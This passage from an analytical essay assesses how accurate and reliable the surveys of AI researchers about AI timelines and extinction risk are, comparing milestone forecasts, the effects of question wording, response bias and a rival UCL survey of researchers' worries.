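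*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives aggregate forecasts of 33.8 years for the Putnam and 43.4 years for publishable theorems, so these errors do not come from the choice of average. The samples were small, with only 45 people answering the Putnam question and 31 the theorem question, but the much larger 2023 survey had the same kind of error. The Grace and colleagues preprint gives an expected wait of 22 years for publishable theorems, and AI took about three. The 2022 panel did much better on the Putnam than its predecessor, with a median date of 2027.

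The forecasts look better when judged by the total number of milestones met. The 2016 panel's ten-year probabilities add up to roughly 13 milestones by 2026. AI has met at least 13, counting Levermore's ten plus the essay, the Putnam and the theorems. It may since have reached others that Levermore marked as unmet, such as translating or reading aloud as well as people do. Respondents who answered the fixed-probabilities question were more optimistic, and their answers imply at least 18. Without grades for the remaining milestones, we can't tell which group came closer.

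### How other forecasters did

Other forecasters have also struggled to predict the pace of AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The round included a question about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert.

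The record stood at 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On May 8, before the round closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December, so the forecasts could be right only if progress then almost stopped.

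Superforecasters did not do visibly better here, since their answer was nearly the same as the experts'. The research group Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. These examples are too few to rank the two groups, but they don't suggest that general forecasting skill would have fixed the surveys' errors.

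Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, in which the site's combined forecasts easily beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before. On the 56 questions about AI, the forecasts' advantage over the rule was about 70% as large as on all questions. This may mean that AI is harder to predict, or just that the site's questions about it are harder.

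Epoch AI's own review covers 421 people who made forecasts about 2025. Most of them came through a newsletter and social media, and they were much more bullish than ESPAI respondents, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Their forecasts were close on several standard tests of AI ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was a score of 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But even looking only one year ahead, they underestimated some changes. They expected 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks where AI reached 82%, and they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

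### From milestones to HLMI

The 2016 panel did not expect far more milestones than AI reached, and the worst errors since then have been underestimates of AI progress. This answers the common objection to the surveys that machine learning researchers habitually overhype their field.

Estimating a date for HLMI from these results is much harder, because HLMI covers every task and so depends on whichever one takes longest. A panel can correctly predict how many tasks AI will master in a decade and still be wrong about which will be last. In 2016, the four milestones with the latest median dates were publishable theorems, the Putnam, a bestselling novel and translating a newly discovered language. AI has reached the first two. The panel expected it to reach the Angry Birds milestone almost immediately, but it still hadn't years after the predicted date. If AI is mastering the tasks that respondents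 saw as the main obstacles earlier than they expected, HLMI might also come sooner than they thought. But it might not if they overlooked other obstacles, such as physical work.

Respondents also don't seem to derive their HLMI dates from their milestone dates. In the Grace and colleagues preprint, the 2023 aggregate forecast puts HLMI 24 years away and solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem 27 years away. This makes little sense, because a machine that is better than people at every task would also be better at mathematics. If the two forecasts come from separate guesses, accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

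Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. The HLMI forecasts can barely be checked yet. The 2016 aggregate gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and HLMI did not arrive by then, but forecasters who disagreed widely about the following decades could all have given that answer.

In Epoch AI's review, the people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The two groups disagreed partly about whether high test scores bring HLMI closer, and both could predict the scores without resolving that disagreement.

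## If the surveys measure opinion, what is that opinion worth?

Anyone who quotes 2047 as a forecast assumes that the people who replied resemble the rest of the field, that wording the questions differently would not have changed their answers, and that their views are close to the truth. Any of these assumptions can hold while another fails.

Even if everyone AI Impacts invited in 2023 had replied, rewording a question could have moved their answers by decades. Stable views can also be wrong. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, and neither side materially changed the other's mind. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts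 and 0.38% among the superforecasters, which can't both be good estimates.

A survey's forecast can also be accurate without a representative sample. If HLMI arrives in 2035, a survey of only enthusiasts may well have given a better forecast than a survey of a perfectly representative sample of the field.

### Do the respondents speak for the field?

Critics mostly suspect bias in the answers about catastrophe. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That median would be weak evidence of what the field thinks if worried people were much more likely to take part.

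In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace argues that respondents were not self-selected for their views on AI risk. A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey sent to about 20,000 people. The invitation did not mention risk, and extinction first comes up on the third page of questions. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people can have left in protest. The evidence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

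Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was also 5%. The headline figure therefore can't be due to people with a long-standing fear of AI, because it stays the same without them.

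However, researchers who consider the subject silly may have skipped the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who didn't want to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and two of them mentioned harm they expected from such research.

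A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose that 48% of the people who did not reply would have done the same. The share for everyone invited would then be

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% ≈ 49.5%,

and the median would fall just below 5%. A ten-point difference between the two groups is enough to change the headline. But if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, a third of everyone invited would still give it. The exact median is fragile, but it would take a far larger bias to make this level of concern rare.

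People who join a sample because the subject interests them can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. This figure isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's, because the question concerned unimpeded AI development and the audience had just heard a talk.

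Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people. She ignored her own invitation because she seldom does extra work for strangers. The low participation of highly cited researchers in 2023 supports her view. So does *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which found that respondents to a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences had lower h-indexes, a measure of output and citations, than the people who did not reply. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the chance respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

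Mitchell also objects that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Analyzing non-response cannot address this objection, because it concerns people who were never invited. ESPAI may represent authors at the leading machine learning venues fairly well, but other people also study AI and its effects.

### Do they hold stable views?

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, so when two groups give very different answers, the difference almost certainly comes from the questions and not the people.

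In 2016, respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years, but those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The two questions still produced very different forecasts in 2023, when the aggregate date for a 50% chance was 17 years away if respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away if they were given years and asked for probabilities.

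Asking about occupations changes the answers even more. The 2016 medians below come from AI Impacts and the 2023 medians from Adamczewski.

| Median answer | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| 2016: chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2023: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| 2023: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The published paper on the 2016 round gives 100 years where this table has 90, but the gap is huge either way. For the chance within 20 years, answers to the two questions differed by a factor of 1,000 in 2016 and 15 in 2023. The aggregate forecasts for 2023 were 2047 for one question and 2116 for the other.

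The order of the dates is also impossible. Grace (2017) points out in *Some survey results!* that full automation of labor cannot come after HLMI, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Yet the 2016 respondents put even the automation of AI research, a single occupation, ten years after HLMI.

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which might account for some of the gap. The gap might also arise because respondents name one of the last jobs to be automated, and so think about particular obstacles, just before they give a date for all jobs. The answers don't show whether naming a job first makes the later date more considered or pulls respondents towards an arbitrary distant number.

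AI Impacts has also tried a less direct method, asking researchers how long they have worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24-year aggregate for HLMI. But each projection covers only one area, and HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human-level performance.

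Respondents' answers about catastrophe vary less than the dates they give for advanced AI, which people most often quote as forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts used four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes, and the medians were all 5% or 10%.

### Which date becomes the headline?

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to find out which of the analysts' choices matter, and found that the choice of curve fitted to each person's answers matters very little. The gamma curves that AI Impacts uses can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some fit poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the aggregate hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched every point exactly.

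The choice of averaging method has a larger effect. Taking the median of everyone's probabilities for each year, rather than the mean, gives a similar midpoint but a narrower spread, because the median gives less weight to the few people who are confident of a very early or very late date. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

Both methods can hide how divided respondents are. One large group puts the probability of full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 near zero and another puts it near 100%, so an average in between describes almost nobody's opinion.

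Combining the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labor changes the headline date more than any other choice. Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of one question and weights them equally, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the usual headline.

Combining the two questions makes sense if both are imperfect measurements of the same belief. If respondents have no settled belief, the combined estimate of 2073 is partly a product of the decision to weight the questions equally. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". He replies that anyone who refuses to combine the two questions should also refuse to combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which AI Impacts already combines.

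He also thinks that readers will pick a single number whatever the analysts do. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, 2047, one gave both dates, and none gave only the later date for full automation.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

The answers about extinction may depend on wording in a way ESPAI has not tested. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from the 2023 report by Ezra Karger and others on the forecasting tournament. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". A shift that large would turn a 5% answer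 into roughly 1 in 20 million.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that someone who believes the probability is tiny, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would answer 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something minuscule. She knows of only one observation of the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, but she would expect lower ones if reflection had this effect.

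The argument about whole numbers holds only if respondents already have a probability in mind and round it badly. They may instead have only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely but possible, and take their idea of a small number from the question. They might answer 5% on a percentage scale, but one in a million after reading about lightning. The comparison with people who have thought more about AI isn't decisive either, because worry may have led them to think about it.

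Researchers may still be less suggestible than the public. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect would be smaller for the tournament's experts because most of them already had views. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could make a massive difference to estimates of risk. AI Impacts could measure the effect on researchers by giving a random half of its next sample the "1 in X" version.

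### Are AI researchers worried?

Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers about the future even though their answers are "probably not a reliable forecast". One is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the surveys show that this is false. In 2017, at the beginning of the project, she wrote that public statements alone could not show whether concern about AI risk came from a loud minority or was widespread among researchers.

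This reason holds even if researchers are not good forecasters. Someone who argues that the public can relax because the experts aren't worried accepts that the experts' opinion counts, so showing that many experts are worried is enough to answer that argument. But someone who never trusted researchers' judgement about the distant future has no reason to start worrying just because researchers are worried.

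There is evidence of widespread concern besides the doubtful percentages. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

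A survey from University College London seems to contradict Grace. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had written AI preprints. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who coded most of the answers, calls the results a corrective to media hype. Karanam says their value lies "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how researchers see risk.

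The same people could produce both results, because the London figure is a share of people, while ESPAI's 5% is the probability that the median respondent gave. A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation. If asked for one main worry, this researcher might well say misinformation, and so would not count towards the 3%. In ESPAI, the same researcher would count among those who give extinction at least a 5% chance.

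When ESPAI used a question more like the London one, its answers were closer to the London survey's. In 2023, respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues also ranked the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme", and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came only seventh. The overall mood was similar too. In the London survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and in ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

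An open question has an advantage over ESPAI because it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents, but its results depend on how the researchers sort the answers. The figure of "only 3%" is partly a result of where O'Donovan and colleagues drew the boundaries between categories. They counted existential risk (3.4%) separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to as much as 12%, more than any single category in their table. Merging the various kinds of misuse would produce an even larger group, at nearly 25%.

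The two teams also disagree about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their survey, and Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations, and the higher rate includes all 7,595 people who started the survey, while the lower one includes only the 4,260 responses that entered the analysis. Counting only people who reached the last question would lower ESPAI's response rate from 15% to 14%.

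O'Donovan and colleagues' main objection to ESPAI is that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and, by asking for probabilities, hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The wide disagreement behind the 2047 headline supports the second criticism. The first also applies to O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey. If researchers have no special insight into the future, the fact that few of them name extinction as their main worry is no evidence that the danger is small. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their survey can show which problems researchers care about most, but the recommendation also needs evidence about the risks themselves.

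### Are the guesses better than the alternatives?

Grace's other reason for asking researchers is that policy already rests on guesses about the future. A government that decides to regulate AI carefully, or to rush ahead, has implicitly guessed how large the harms and benefits will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Unlike her point about worried researchers, this reason depends on how accurate the researchers' guesses are, but they only need to be more accurate than the alternatives.

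Dietterich doubts that the answers meet even this standard. He told Scientific American that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts doesn't ask them to justify their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace admits that it isn't clear which catastrophes respondents have in mind, and that literal extinction may be a small part of what they imagine.

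Dietterich also objects that some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This objection applies to the question about HLMI's long-run impact, but not to the three direct questions about extinction, whose medians are at least as high.

Other critics in the article distrust the survey because AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. In the FAQ, Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the team would distort its results, but critics such as the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt also worry about who sets the agenda. Even accurate answers can draw attention to the subjects that a survey's organisers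 chose.

Dietterich would rather fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees, and writes that the survey answers are often a better reason for urgent, dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. But existing explicit models give conflicting dates. Grace and colleagues list median dates for human-level or transformative AI that range from 2052, in a model based on the computing power of brains, to later than 3000, in one based on the number of insights still needed. Readers can at least inspect a model's assumptions, which they can't do with a respondent's guess.

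Grace doesn't directly compare researchers' guesses with those of policymakers. The 2016 milestones give her some support, since that panel judged the overall pace of progress about right, although its forecasts were little help in telling which tasks would come first. Researchers' guesses might therefore be better than those of a decision-maker who has never thought about the subject, but they are not much help to one who already follows AI closely.

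The usefulness of the dates also depends on the decision they inform. A government that needs to know whether most jobs will be automatable by 2060 gets opposite answers from the two headline questions. If it is deciding whether to start preparing now, the early end of the range matters more, and there the answers to the two questions are closer together. The 2023 aggregate forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation of labor by 2037.

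Even that agreement is weaker than it looks. Among people who answered the fixed-years question in 2023, the median respondent gave full automation within ten years a 0% chance, while the mean was 6%. The early part of the curve comes mainly from a minority who take the possibility seriously, and a government that acts on it is acting on the chance that they are right.
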